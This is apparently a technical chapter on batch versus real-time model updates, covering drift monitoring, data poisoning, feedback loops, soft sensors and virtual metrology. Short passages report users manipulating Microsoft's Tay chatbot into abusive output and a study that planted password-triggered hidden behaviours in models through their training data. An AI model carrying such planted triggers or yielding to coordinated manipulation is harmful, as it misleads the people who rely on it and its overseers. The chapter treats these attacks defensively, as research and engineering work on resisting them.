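Records also matter when several things change together. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that automates experiments on recommendation models. The system's software, underlying language model, tasks and stored experience all changed during the same migration, so the paper can't attribute its historical results to any one of these changes.

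Small losses can add up under real-time updates just as they can over many batch releases, so monitoring must also compare the current model with the last fully tested version. Suppose each hour's updates change 0.3% of the model's decisions on a fixed set of 10,000 inputs. Every comparison with the previous hour would stay under a 1% limit, but if the changes don't cancel out, a comparison with the tested version would exceed a 2% limit after seven hours. These comparisons need no labels, but they can't show whether the new decisions are better. Reaching the limit should lead to a full test, and possibly a pause in updates, before anyone decides on a rollback.

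The incoming data needs its own checks, because a bad file can spread as fast as a bad model. Cloudflare, whose network protects websites, uses a machine-learning model to judge whether requests come from people or bots. Every few minutes, it refreshes the file that lists the model's input features. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and doubled its size, according to a statement by chief executive Matthew Prince quoted in Willison (2025). ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, reports that the file listed over 200 features instead of about 60.

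The file exceeded a fixed limit in Cloudflare's newer software, which crashed and returned errors to users. Machines loaded the file at different times, so some kept working with the old one and the failures came and went. Stas in Ops (2025), a technical blog, reports that the older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0. Checking the number of features before sending the file would have taken less than a second and could have prevented both failures. The machines with the older software reported no error, but an alarm for too many identical scores would also have caught the fault on them.

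## Corrupted data and feedback loops in updates

An update changes a model through its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model. A careless inspector or a broken camera can corrupt the data by accident, and someone can also corrupt it deliberately, which is called poisoning. A model can also distort its own training data, because its decisions affect which cases and outcomes the operator sees next.

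Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in its *Machine learning principles* that retraining on data from operation lets possibly untrusted sources change a model's behaviour. This applies to batch updates as well as real-time ones, but the timing differs. Suppose an inspector enters one wrong verdict on the pump line, where batch releases come every ten days and use the last 30 days of data:

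| | Batch updates | Real-time updates |
|---|---|---|
| First effect on outputs | 1.5 to 11.5 days after the verdict arrives | Seconds after it arrives |
| How long it lasts | Three releases, or 30 days | Half its weight is gone in about three days |
| Who can inspect it first | Inspectors before training, engineers before release | Software only |

The half-life comes from the simple model described earlier, which gives each new verdict a weight of 0.001. A single wrong verdict therefore lasts longer under batch updates. If wrong verdicts keep arriving, new ones replace those that fade, and the real-time model stays wrong. Removing wrong verdicts from a real-time model is also harder, because the operator has to roll back the model and replay the sound data. With batch updates, engineers can delete the bad records and retrain.

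### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016. Its website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by 25 March. Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked a weakness that a coordinated group exploited.

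Neowin reports that some of Tay's worst messages repeated users' words on request, so it is only partly clear that the model learned bad behaviour from its users, as people often claim. The case still shows how little time an operator has to react when anyone can supply input and the results are public at once.

### Evidence on corrupted training data

Batch updates can also fail badly if nobody notices that the data is corrupted. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed to learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything different. They then added attack records to the "normal" training data and tested the detectors on clean data.

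Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 score of four of the five best detectors by about half or more. One that measures the distance to the nearest training records fell from 0.85 to 0.34, because an attack record among the normal ones gives similar attacks a close "normal" neighbour. Two methods that summarise the data as a whole, PCA and a one-class SVM, started lower, at 0.81, but never lost more than 0.07, even with 10% contamination.

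A detector's score on clean data therefore predicted its robustness poorly. Operators who plan frequent retraining could repeat this test on copies of their own data. The results in a real plant might be worse, because Ozbek and colleagues always set the alarm threshold on clean, labelled data. They also used only one dataset.

An outsider may be able to reach only a much smaller share of the data than in the water-treatment tests. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites work showing that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset. That would be 40,000 images in a set of 400 million, but the share is a hundredth of the smallest one in those tests.

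The evidence on real-time learning is weaker. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) corrupted the labels of five models that learn continuously to recognise attacks in network traffic. With 40% of the labels wrong, one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 19%, while two others stayed at 94%. Those two scores may not show robustness, because they match those of a model that always gives the most common answer, which probably remained the most common after the corruption.

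Their defence, adversarial training, added extra corrupted examples to each training batch. It raised one model's accuracy from 6% to 91% when all the labels were wrong, but lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 11% when all the labels were right, so an operator couldn't leave the defence switched on. Drift alarms didn't reliably reveal the corruption. For the simplest model, one detector raised 13 alarms with correct labels, 13 with 40% of them wrong and 10 with all of them wrong.

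### Checking data before training

The operator needs a record of each training example's provenance, meaning where it came from. For a verdict on the pump line, this would include the inspector, the time, the camera software and any later changes. Suppose the factory discovers that the night-shift inspector misjudged shallow cracks for two weeks. If that inspector entered 50 verdicts a day, provenance records would let the factory discard only those 700 instead of all 3,500 from the two weeks. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) treats training data as part of the supply chain, so a factory should ask for the same records when it buys photographs from a supplier.

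Admission rules determine which records may enter the training data. The factory might accept verdicts only from inspectors who have signed in, and only on housings that passed through their station. Some plants retrain their detectors only on data that raised no alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) points out that this rule is weak when the detector keeps changing. Each small change in the data that the detector accepts can shift what it treats as normal, and the shifted detector is then used to screen the next data. Using a frozen reference model or fixed physical limits for admission avoids this problem.

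Quarantine means holding new records back for a time before training. A two-day quarantine on the pump line would make the model two days older, which would cost about 80 euros a day at the rate of ageing calculated earlier. In those two days, a second inspector could recheck some of the housings. Twenty random rechecks have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake if 10% of the first inspector's verdicts are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 1% are wrong.

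The factory can find more mistakes by also rechecking verdicts that disagree with the reference model. But rechecking labels can miss poisoning altogether. *SAGE* describes poisoned examples with altered inputs and correct labels, which an inspector would approve.

A model no longer updates in real time if its data is held for two days. One compromise is to let data from established sources through immediately and hold back data from new sources.

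### Limiting each source and protecting the test set

Suppose one inspector supplies 100 of the 250 daily verdicts and gets 30% of them wrong. Those mistakes make up 12% of the day's training data. The software can limit any inspector to 20% of the total weight by giving each of these verdicts a weight w:

100w / (100w + 150) = 0.20

The solution is w = 0.375, which halves the share of wrong verdicts to 6%. But the factory then also gives less weight to an inspector who works quickly and well. On a public platform, one person may have many accounts, so the limit should also cover groups of accounts, such as all those created in the same week.

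The operator also needs a trusted test set that live data can't enter. Two inspectors could independently label housings picked at random from the line, and the factory could store the results where the training software can't change or learn from them. The factory should add new cases only through the same procedure.

Even a clean test set reveals only the behaviour its cases trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in models through their training data, including some that appear only when the input contains a password, which an ordinary test set wouldn't include. The behaviours survived 11 defences that acted only on the training data, even when another model paraphrased every example. The researchers therefore suggest also auditing the trained model and examining its internals.

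### Limiting total movement

Suppose the pump factory accepts any update that raises the share of missed cracks by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If 200 updates in a row each use the full allowance, the total rise is

200 · 0.1 = 20 points

The model would go from missing 10% of cracks to missing 30%, even though every update passed. This would take about five and a half years with releases every ten days, but just over eight days with hourly updates.

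A limit on the total change from a fixed reference model, as described earlier, prevents this. If m(t) is the share of cracks missed on the trusted test set after update t, and m(ref) is the reference model's share, the two rules are

m(t) − m(t−1) ≤ 0.1 points

m(t) − m(ref) ≤ 2 points

The total limit would stop the steady rise after 20 updates, but it would also cause some false alarms. If each update moved the result up or down by 0.1 points at random, the total would reach two points within 200 updates about one time in six.

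The reference must stay the same until a new version passes a full test and a person approves it. If the software replaced the reference after every update, the limit on total change would add nothing to the limit per update. The NCSC suggests having a person check any model that differs significantly from either its original or its previous version.

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study models that learn a series of tasks, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version. They show mathematically that if an attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all tasks, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer, even when each shift is limited in size. The shifts can look just like legitimate changes in the data.

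The outlook is better if the attacker corrupts only a fixed number of tasks, K, out of a growing total, T. For linear models, the error remaining after Hu and Duan's defence shrinks in proportion to K²/T. Twice as many corrupted tasks would therefore require four times as many tasks in total for the same guarantee. The defence compares the two latest updates and calculates a score that excludes the influence of earlier ones. If the score is far above its recent average, the software discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which one was bad.

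In a test with 100 image-recognition tasks, ten were corrupted. Accuracy looked stable, but the score rose sharply at every attack. Another method, which mixes stored clean examples into each update, held up fairly well but did worse than the penalty methods when the corruption was frequent. Comparing the score with its own recent average could still miss a slow, steady change, so a fixed reference is still necessary.

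### Feedback loops

A model can receive misleading data even if every record is correct. Suppose a payment company blocks any payment with an estimated fraud risk above 10%. It learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the payment through, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. A new group of shops sends 1,000 payments a month, and 5% of them are fraudulent, but three of the first 20 are. Three or more frauds in the first 20 would occur by chance about one time in 13.

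The updated filter estimates the risk at 15% and blocks the whole group. The company then sees no more outcomes for the group, so every later version learns from the same 20 payments and keeps blocking it. If the first 20 payments had contained no fraud, the filter would have let the next ones through and soon corrected its estimate. The filter therefore tends to correct mistakes that let payments through, but it can go on blocking payments by mistake indefinitely. If the company counted blocked payments as fraud, the estimate would rise to 98% after a month.

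Faster updates make this kind of mistake more likely. A real-time filter could block the group as soon as the third report of fraud arrived. A filter updated every ten days would probably have data on more outcomes by its next update, and its estimate would be closer to 5%. A real-time system can get some of the same protection by requiring, say, 200 known outcomes before it blocks a whole group.

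In a plant, a feedback loop can make a model underestimate the risk of failure. If a model predicts that a hot bearing will fail and technicians replace it, the maintenance log shows no failure. A new version trained on that log may learn that hot bearings are safe. Technicians can prevent this by examining the old bearing and recording its condition.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model that influences its own data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. Each retraining finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model produced:

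θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Retraining is certain to approach a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data shifts when the model changes. The loss must curve upwards around its lowest point, and γ is its minimum curvature. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. The data must shift little enough in response to the model that each retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so with a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings reduce it about a thousandfold.

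If the condition fails, retraining may never produce a stable model. A navigation app might send all drivers to one road, retrain on data from the resulting jam, and then send them all to another road, which also jams.

Even a stable model can have a large effect on outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. If the chance is 70% at a prediction of 50% and rises by 0.2 points for each point the prediction is higher, a prediction of 70% raises the chance to 74%. Retraining then gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and with further retraining both converge to 75%. The predictions are then perfectly calibrated and no drift detector would raise an alarm, although the model has raised the chance by five points.

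The stable model isn't the most accurate one either. Predicting an 83% chance of default would give a lower average squared error, because it would raise the actual chance of default to 77% and make the outcome easier to predict. A bank that pursued accuracy this way would cause more defaults. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and the most accurate parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

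They also prove that small training steps, which resemble real-time updates, can reach a stable model, but under a stricter condition on ε. The proof assumes that the data at each step already reflects the current model. A fraud filter that updates every minute would not meet this assumption, because reports of fraud take weeks to arrive.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because people react to decisions and never see the parameters. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect drift caused by a model's own predictions. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, performative prediction assumes that the data responds smoothly, while related models start from people's goals.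 Those related models may suit fraud better, since fraudsters change their behaviour to get past the filter.

### Random decisions and control groups

The payment company can break its loop by letting through a random 10% of the payments it would otherwise block. For the new group of shops, that means 100 payments a month, about five of them fraudulent if the true fraud rate is 5%. At that rate, the fraud rate in the sample will be below the 10% limit about 97 times in 100, and the company can then stop blocking the group. When it retrains the filter, each of these payments should count ten times, as in the weighted audits described earlier.

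The cost depends on how many of the payments are fraudulent. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs 100 euros and a legitimate one earns 11. If 5% of the payments are fraudulent, the sample earns about 545 euros a month, and unblocking the whole group would earn about 5,450. If 15% are fraudulent, the sample loses about 565 euros a month. The company could limit its losses by excluding large payments, but it would then learn nothing about the large ones.

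Random decisions reveal missing outcomes, but the coin example requires a comparison with cases that the model doesn't influence. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework omits the case in which no model is in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. To measure this effect, a bank could give a random control group of borrowers a standard interest rate and compare their defaults with those of borrowers whose rates depend on the model.

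If 5% of borrowers default with the model's rates and 4% with the standard rate, the bank needs about 6,700 borrowers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also has to wait until borrowers have had time to default. If the model earns the bank an extra 50 euros per loan, the control group costs the bank about 335,000 euros.

The bank should also keep the control group's data separate from the serving model's training data. It can then train one model on each set and compare the two on the same applicants. If the gap between them widens with every update, the serving model is probably learning from the effects of its own decisions. A control group can still miss effects that reach everyone. For example, if fraudsters have changed their methods because of a filter, payments that bypass the filter will show the new methods too.

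## Updating models in factories and process plants

The camera on the pump line checks finished parts, but many industrial models estimate a property of the product while the plant is still making it. Suppose a chemical plant makes a resin that should leave the reactor with a viscosity of 50 units. A technician takes a sample to the laboratory every eight hours. Between samples, a soft sensor estimates the viscosity once a minute. A soft sensor is a model that uses continuous instrument readings, here temperatures, pressures and flows, to estimate a property that is slow or expensive to measure directly. A controller adjusts the feed of thickener to keep the estimate at 50.

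The resin plant gets 1,440 estimates a day but only three labels. At that rate, it would need eleven months to collect 1,000 labelled cases, while the pump factory could do so in four days. The resin plant therefore can't put every new version through a release gate that requires 1,000 labelled cases.

The controller makes monitoring even harder. If the soft sensor reads 2 units too low, the controller adds thickener until the estimate is back at 50, and the resin leaves the reactor at 52. An operator who watched only the model's outputs would see nothing wrong, although the thickener feed would have risen.

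### Why plant models go out of date

Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, say that models age because the data change, the hardware wears out, or someone updates the surrounding system. According to *Measurement Uncertainty* (2024), servicing a workstation or replacing a tool can invalidate a model that estimates measurements. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) adds weather as a cause, and points out that plants can't easily run time-consuming fault tests under many conditions to get more training data.

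In the resin plant, different causes would need different responses:

| Change | Effect on the soft sensor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer ages | Its readings fall a little every week | Recalibrate or replace the thermometer |
| A software update sends temperatures in Fahrenheit | Estimates jump at once | Correct the conversion |
| Technicians clean the heat exchanger | The same resin now needs a lower temperature | Take extra samples and retrain if they disagree with the estimates |
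| A supplier changes the raw material | The same temperatures give a different viscosity | Retrain on new laboratory values |

Retraining would be the wrong response to the first two, because the retrained model would fail again after the repair, as with the swapped colour channels.

CRISP-ML(Q) is a guide to machine-learning projects, written by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin. It extends an older data-mining guide by adding a maintenance phase for models in service, which has two tasks, monitoring and updating. For monitoring, engineers compare incoming data and outputs with those from training, check performance where labels exist, and decide whether an update is worth its cost. For updating, they collect new data and preferably adjust the existing model instead of training one from scratch. Before release, they repeat the full evaluation, including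 a comparison with earlier versions.

Studer and colleagues also call for the ability to restore an earlier model, and for limits on what a model can do if its actions affect its own future data. In the resin plant, such a limit might stop the controller from changing the thickener feed by more than 5% an hour. They say their process is not designed for safety-critical systems, so a plant where a wrong estimate could cause an explosion would need further safeguards.

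The guide does not specify how often to update. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, suggests retraining daily or weekly for slow drift, and after an alarm when errors stay high for several periods in a row. According to the paper, the choice depends on how fast the process drifts, when technicians service the instruments and how many labels the plant has.

### How soft sensors adapt

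One of four common ways to keep a soft sensor current is to use a moving window, which means refitting the model to the latest measurements, for example the last 30 laboratory values, covering ten days of resin production. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) recommends this where sensors drift or get replaced in ways that the plant's old records don't contain, but points out that the laboratory has to keep supplying values. A short window follows changes quickly, but if the plant ran at almost the same temperature for those ten days, the model can't learn from them what a different temperature would do. A fixed window length can also be wrong some of the time. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) reports that fixed-length windows failed on sharp drifts in data from a debutanizer, a refinery column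 that separates butane from heavier liquids.

A recursive model adjusts its parameters slightly with each new laboratory value instead of refitting from scratch. Recursive partial least squares, a widely used version, first combines many related readings into a few summary values, which helps when, for example, twenty thermometers in one column rise and fall together.

The software builds a just-in-time model only when someone needs an estimate. It searches a library of past cases for those most similar to the current readings, fits a small model to them, makes the estimate and discards the model. If the plant returns to a product it last made in spring, the software finds the spring cases, so it doesn't lose older patterns as a recursive model can. The library still needs new laboratory values when the plant meets conditions that have never occurred before.

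Bias correction leaves the model unchanged and adds a number to its output. Each laboratory value gives a residual, the difference between that value and the corrected estimate at the moment of sampling. The software then adds a fraction K of the residual to the correction:

new correction = old correction + K · residual

King says in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, an article for chemical engineers, that plants typically set K to around 0.35. The timing of the comparison matters because laboratory systems often record when a sample was due, not when the technician took it. If the viscosity is rising by half a unit an hour and the technician is an hour late, the residual is wrong by half a unit even if the laboratory makes no mistake.

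King considers this use of K flawed because every random laboratory error enters the correction. According to him, this multiplies the variance of the soft sensor's error by 1 + K², a 12% increase for K = 0.35. His formula includes only the newest laboratory error. If the errors are independent, including the remaining effect of earlier ones raises the factor to 2/(2 − K), a 21% increase.

His alternative is a plain CUSUM of the residuals, without an allowance. Random errors make it wander around a level line, while a lasting bias makes it slope. The engineer uses the slope as the correction. In his example, he measures the slope over six laboratory results. The traditional method would have made 92% of the correction by then, so waiting has only a small disadvantage. A correction averaged over six results still raises the variance by about 17%, so most of the benefit comes from not correcting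 the soft sensor when the line is level.

Quelhas and Pinto, in *Soft sensor models*, analysed a plant that corrects each estimate by the full latest residual. The average error falls to zero, but the variance is double that with no correction, because each estimate also carries the random error of the last comparison. The doubling assumes that errors at successive samples are unrelated. Removing a bias that lasts for weeks can be worth the extra variation. Quelhas and Pinto suggest correcting by only part of the latest residual, and a simple trade-off between average error and variance gives a half. Because their scheme doesn't accumulate corrections, correcting by half would leave half of a lasting bias in place.

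### Weekly recalibration and correction at every sample

The difference between batch and real-time updates is easy to calculate for a soft sensor that drifts steadily. Suppose an ageing thermometer lowers the resin plant's estimate by another 0.1 units in the eight hours between samples. If engineers recalibrate once a week, the error reaches 2.1 units after 21 samples.

If software instead corrects the estimate by 30% of the residual at each sample, the residual follows

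next residual = 0.7 · residual + 0.1

and settles where the two sides are equal, at 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 units. Each correction then removes 0.1 units, exactly what the drift adds before the next one. Averaged over time, the error is about 0.28 units, compared with 1.05 under weekly recalibration.

Now suppose the laboratory reports a value that is 5 units too high. The software adds 30% of that error to the correction, which shifts the estimate by 1.5 units. Each later sample removes 30% of the remaining shift, reducing it to 1.05, 0.74, 0.51, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.18. The shift takes six samples, or two days, to fall below 0.25. With weekly recalibration, an engineer looking at 21 residuals would probably notice the odd one and leave it out.

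Correcting at every sample can still be better on average. It reduces the total error over a week's 21 sampling intervals by about 16 units, while one faulty value adds at most 5, so the laboratory would have to report more than three faulty values a week to cancel the benefit. But the average isn't the only concern if a single bad batch of resin could ruin a customer's product.

Choosing a different fraction changes the balance. The third column below assumes that ordinary laboratory errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 units:

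| Fraction corrected | Error from drift | Variation from laboratory errors | Shift from one value 5 too high | Samples until the shift is below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1 |

No correction fraction works well in every case, so the plant also needs to check the laboratory values. One rule is to hold back any correction with a residual above 2 units and take a fresh sample. If the new result arrives, say, two hours later and disagrees with the first, the software discards the first and corrects by the usual 30% of the residual. If the two agree, the laboratory has probably not made a chance mistake, so the software can correct by the full residual.

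| Event | Correction without the rule | Correction with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory value 5 too high | Shifts the estimate by 1.5 units | Two hours late, but no shift |
| One laboratory value 1.5 too high | Shifts the estimate by 0.45 units | The same, because the residual is only 1.83 |
| The estimate really falls 3 units behind | Within 0.25 of the usual error after seven samples | Nothing for two hours, then all at once |
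| The laboratory instrument reads 5 too high every time | Approaches 5 units over several days | Reaches 5 units as soon as the second result agrees |

When the change is real, the rule leaves the error at 3.3 units for two hours, whereas an immediate correction would have cut it to 2.3. The delay is eight hours if the plant can't take an extra sample. But the full correction that follows more than makes up for the delay, because partial corrections would take over two days.

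The last row shows that two measurements can agree and both be wrong. Measuring the same bottle twice would not reveal a contaminated sample, and taking a second sample would not reveal a badly calibrated instrument. The laboratory could check the calibration by also measuring a standard liquid of known viscosity. The rule would cause few unnecessary samples, because with laboratory errors of the size assumed above, ordinary variation would trigger it about once in ten months.

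Recursive models need a similar check. In *A Bayesian Supervisory Approach of Outlier Detection for Recursive Soft Sensor Update*, Galicia, He and Wang propose checking new data for outliers before using it to update the soft sensor. Tests on data without outliers can overstate how well recursive methods work. According to *Online Outlier Detection with a Bayesian Supervisory Approach for Recursive Soft Sensor*, an earlier comparison of update schemes used industrial data from which the researchers had already removed all the outliers, although partial least squares is known to be sensitive to them.

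### Faults that steady correction hides

The corrected soft sensor in the example has the same error, 0.33 units, on the first and the thirtieth of the month, so a control chart of the residuals would show a flat line. Meanwhile, the thermometer has kept getting worse. After 90 samples, the correction has grown to about 8.8 units, and the resin is still close to its target only because the software compensates for the failing thermometer.

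When a technician replaces the thermometer, the model's own estimate is right again, but the software still adds 8.8 units to it. If each sample corrected 30% of the remaining error, it would take ten samples, or more than three days, to bring the error below 0.25 units. The plant should therefore reset the correction at every repair and take a sample immediately afterwards. Other equipment, such as an overheating alarm, may also depend on the faulty thermometer, and correcting the viscosity estimate does not correct the temperature reading that the alarm uses.

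The correction may also work only under the conditions in which the software learned it. Quelhas and Pinto show that adding one number works if the hidden change adds a constant amount to the true value, but not if its effect depends on the inputs. Suppose a worn flow meter reads 10% low, and the estimate rises by half a unit for every unit of flow. At a flow of 100, the right correction is 5 units. If the plant then cuts the flow to 60, the right correction is 3, but the software still adds 5, so a fault that the correction had hidden for weeks now causes an error of 2 units.

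Operators therefore have to monitor the accumulated correction as well as the residuals. In the example, a limit of 3 units on the total correction would trigger an alarm after 33 samples, or eleven days. A limit of 1 unit on the change over a week would trigger an alarm after 13 samples, or just over four days. The total correction is the gap between the corrected soft sensor and its original version, so monitoring it gives the same comparison as running the original as a reference model, with little extra effort. A recursive model has no single correction to monitor, so it needs a full reference model.

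This kind of alarm doesn't show whether the thermometer or the resin has changed. A second thermometer or written records could help the operator find out. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, describe ROAM, an added layer that reads shift logs, maintenance records and a small set of process signals. They note that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, during which a biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules. A log entry such as "new drum of catalyst at 14:00" could show the operator within minutes that the process has changed and the instruments are fine.

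### Virtual metrology in chip making

Chip makers call their soft sensors virtual metrology. A silicon wafer holds several thousand chips on average and goes through a couple of hundred process steps, according to *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023). Factories don't have the time or money to measure every wafer after a step, so they measure a sample, and a model estimates the rest from the machines' readings.

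Factories also use the estimates to adjust the machines. In run-to-run control, software changes the settings for the next wafers based on the results of the last ones. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021) explains that doing this well would require measuring every wafer, which virtual metrology avoids. A wrong estimate can therefore make the software change the settings of a machine that was working well.

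*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAPE, a method that combines both update regimes. Engineers train a simple linear model once, as the main model, and then freeze it. Two small components correct its estimates as real measurements arrive. Because the three parts are added together, engineers can see how much of each estimate comes from the frozen model and how much from recent corrections.

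One component keeps a running average of the frozen model's residuals for the whole factory, for each machine, for each chamber (the compartment where the wafer is processed) and for each combination of machine and chamber. It gives more weight to averages based on many wafers. Suppose, with only one of these averages in use, the frozen model estimates that a line on the chip is 50.0 nanometres wide and the chamber's correction is +0.4, so the factory works with 50.4. Later a measuring tool finds 51.4. The factory now has the true value for that wafer, and it also learns that the frozen model was 1.4 too low. If each measurement has a weight of 10%, the correction becomes

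0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 1.4 = 0.5

and the next wafer from that chamber with the same readings gets an estimate of 50.5. A further term reacts faster when a shift is extreme.

The other component deals with individual readings whose influence has changed. It multiplies a few of them, z, by weights w, and adjusts the weights after each measurement by

new w = old w + η · e · z / (|z|² + λ)

where e is the latest error, η the size of the step and λ a small constant that prevents division by zero. With η = 0.5 and two readings of 2 and 1, an error of 1 raises the weights by 0.2 and 0.1. For the same readings, the estimate then rises by 0.5, which removes half the error. Larger readings get larger changes because they could have contributed more to the mistake.

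Choi and colleagues, who work at Samsung and two Korean universities, tested GRAPE on 899 and 5,798 wafers from an etching process, in order of production. They trained the models on the first quarter, used the next 15% for tuning and a first test, and kept the last 60% for a blind test. The table gives the root mean squared error in the blind test, which counts large errors more heavily:

| Method | 899 wafers | 5,798 wafers |
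|---|---|---|
| Linear model without updates | 1.297 | 1.138 |
| Linear model that keeps learning | 0.988 | 0.810 |
| AdaOTP, an adaptive group of models | 0.231 | 0.815 |
| GRAPE | 0.210 | 0.796 |

On the smaller dataset, the measured values jumped abruptly, and the fixed model's predictions stayed near the old level. Much of GRAPE's large advantage there comes from following that jump. The comparison didn't include the simplest baseline, repeating the last measured value, which would also have followed it. GRAPE's error on this dataset also depended heavily on its design, more than tripling to 0.734 when a neural network replaced the frozen linear model. On the larger dataset, GRAPE had the lowest error of all the methods but explained only about a fifth of the variation between wafers.

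The test replayed stored data and supplied each wafer's true value right after the estimate. Choi and colleagues note that factories typically measure only a sample of wafers. With a weight of 10%, a chamber's running average needs 22 measurements to reflect 90% of a jump. If the chamber processes 100 wafers a day and the factory measures four of them, that would take about five hours in the replay but five and a half days in the factory.

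### Evidence from plants

Few published studies use real plant data to compare ways of updating a model. Dasari's 3,933 runs include no factory data because the pump-sensor readings were unsuitable. The existing studies measure how accurate the estimates were, but contain little information on spoiled batches or updates that caused harm in operation.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes work with Uddeholm, a Swedish steelmaker. Electroslag remelting, which purifies steel, begins with a pump lowering the pressure in the furnace chamber for up to 20 minutes. The model uses the first two minutes of pressure readings to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach, so that workers can stop a failing run early. The label, the lowest pressure actually reached, is available when the run ends, far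 sooner than most laboratory results.

The framework scores the quality of each block of data from 0 to 100, based on missing values, anomalies, values outside the permitted range and differences from earlier data. It leaves blocks that score below a set limit out of training, and retrains the model when a drift detector raises an alarm. A lenient limit of 25 gave the best results. A limit of 90 removed about 47% of the data and made the predictions worse, because much of the removed data was still useful.

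Bayram and colleagues report a 12% improvement in mean absolute error with the most sensitive drift detector. The model retrained 20 times and had an error just below 0.51, compared with just above 0.58 for the standard approach. R², the share of variation that the model explains, rose by only about one percentage point, from 93% to 94%. Retraining 30 times at fixed intervals gave an error of about 0.58, so retraining after drift alarms worked better here than retraining on a schedule, the opposite of Dasari's overall result for fixed models. Having labels within 20 minutes may have helped the alarm-based approach.

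They also report a fourfold reduction in delay. The figures behind it, 802 and 193 seconds, are totals for processing the whole dataset, not the wait for a single prediction. Part of the reduction comes from using a model to estimate the quality scores instead of calculating them directly. All the results come from one process at one company, and other researchers can't check them because the data are confidential.

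Khuat, Peng and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly comparing batch and real-time updates in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data*. They studied bioreactors, tanks in which living cells produce medicines, at the biotechnology company CSL. An optical instrument scanned the tank every 45 to 55 minutes, and models estimated glucose, lactate and ammonium from each scan. Laboratory values arrived twice a day. They used prequential evaluation to compare models that never changed, models updated once a day, and models updated as soon as a laboratory value came in.

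One run used the same nutrients as the 34 earlier runs in the training data, but an accident raised its glucose to about four times the normal level. Two more runs used new nutrients and a new feeding plan, each with a different line of cells. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the range of true values, for a model trained on all 34 runs and then retrained:

| Run | Substance | No updates | Daily | At each laboratory value |
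|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar nutrients | Glucose | 7.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Familiar nutrients | Ammonium | 29.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| New nutrients, cell line A | Glucose | 20.8% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| New nutrients, cell line A | Ammonium | 37.4% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| New nutrients, cell line B | Glucose | 17.3% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| New nutrients, cell line B | Ammonium | 47.3% | 12.1% | 9.1% |

Updating after each laboratory value was better every time, but daily updates brought most of the benefit. With lactate included, daily updates achieved between 79% and 98% of the total improvement in this model. The gap is small partly because the laboratory produced only two values a day, so the faster method could update the model only twice as often.

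The way a model learned also affected its accuracy. With new nutrients, a model retrained on all 34 old runs plus a few new values adapted slowly, because the old data outweighed the new. Its error for glucose in cell line A was 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for a just-in-time model that used the 30 most similar cases and 5.1% for a model that had started from a single run and kept learning. Averaging the estimates of all four models tested gave a lower error than any single model for all three substances in cell line B. With familiar nutrients, the retrained model did slightly better than the averaged estimate for glucose and clearly better for lactate.

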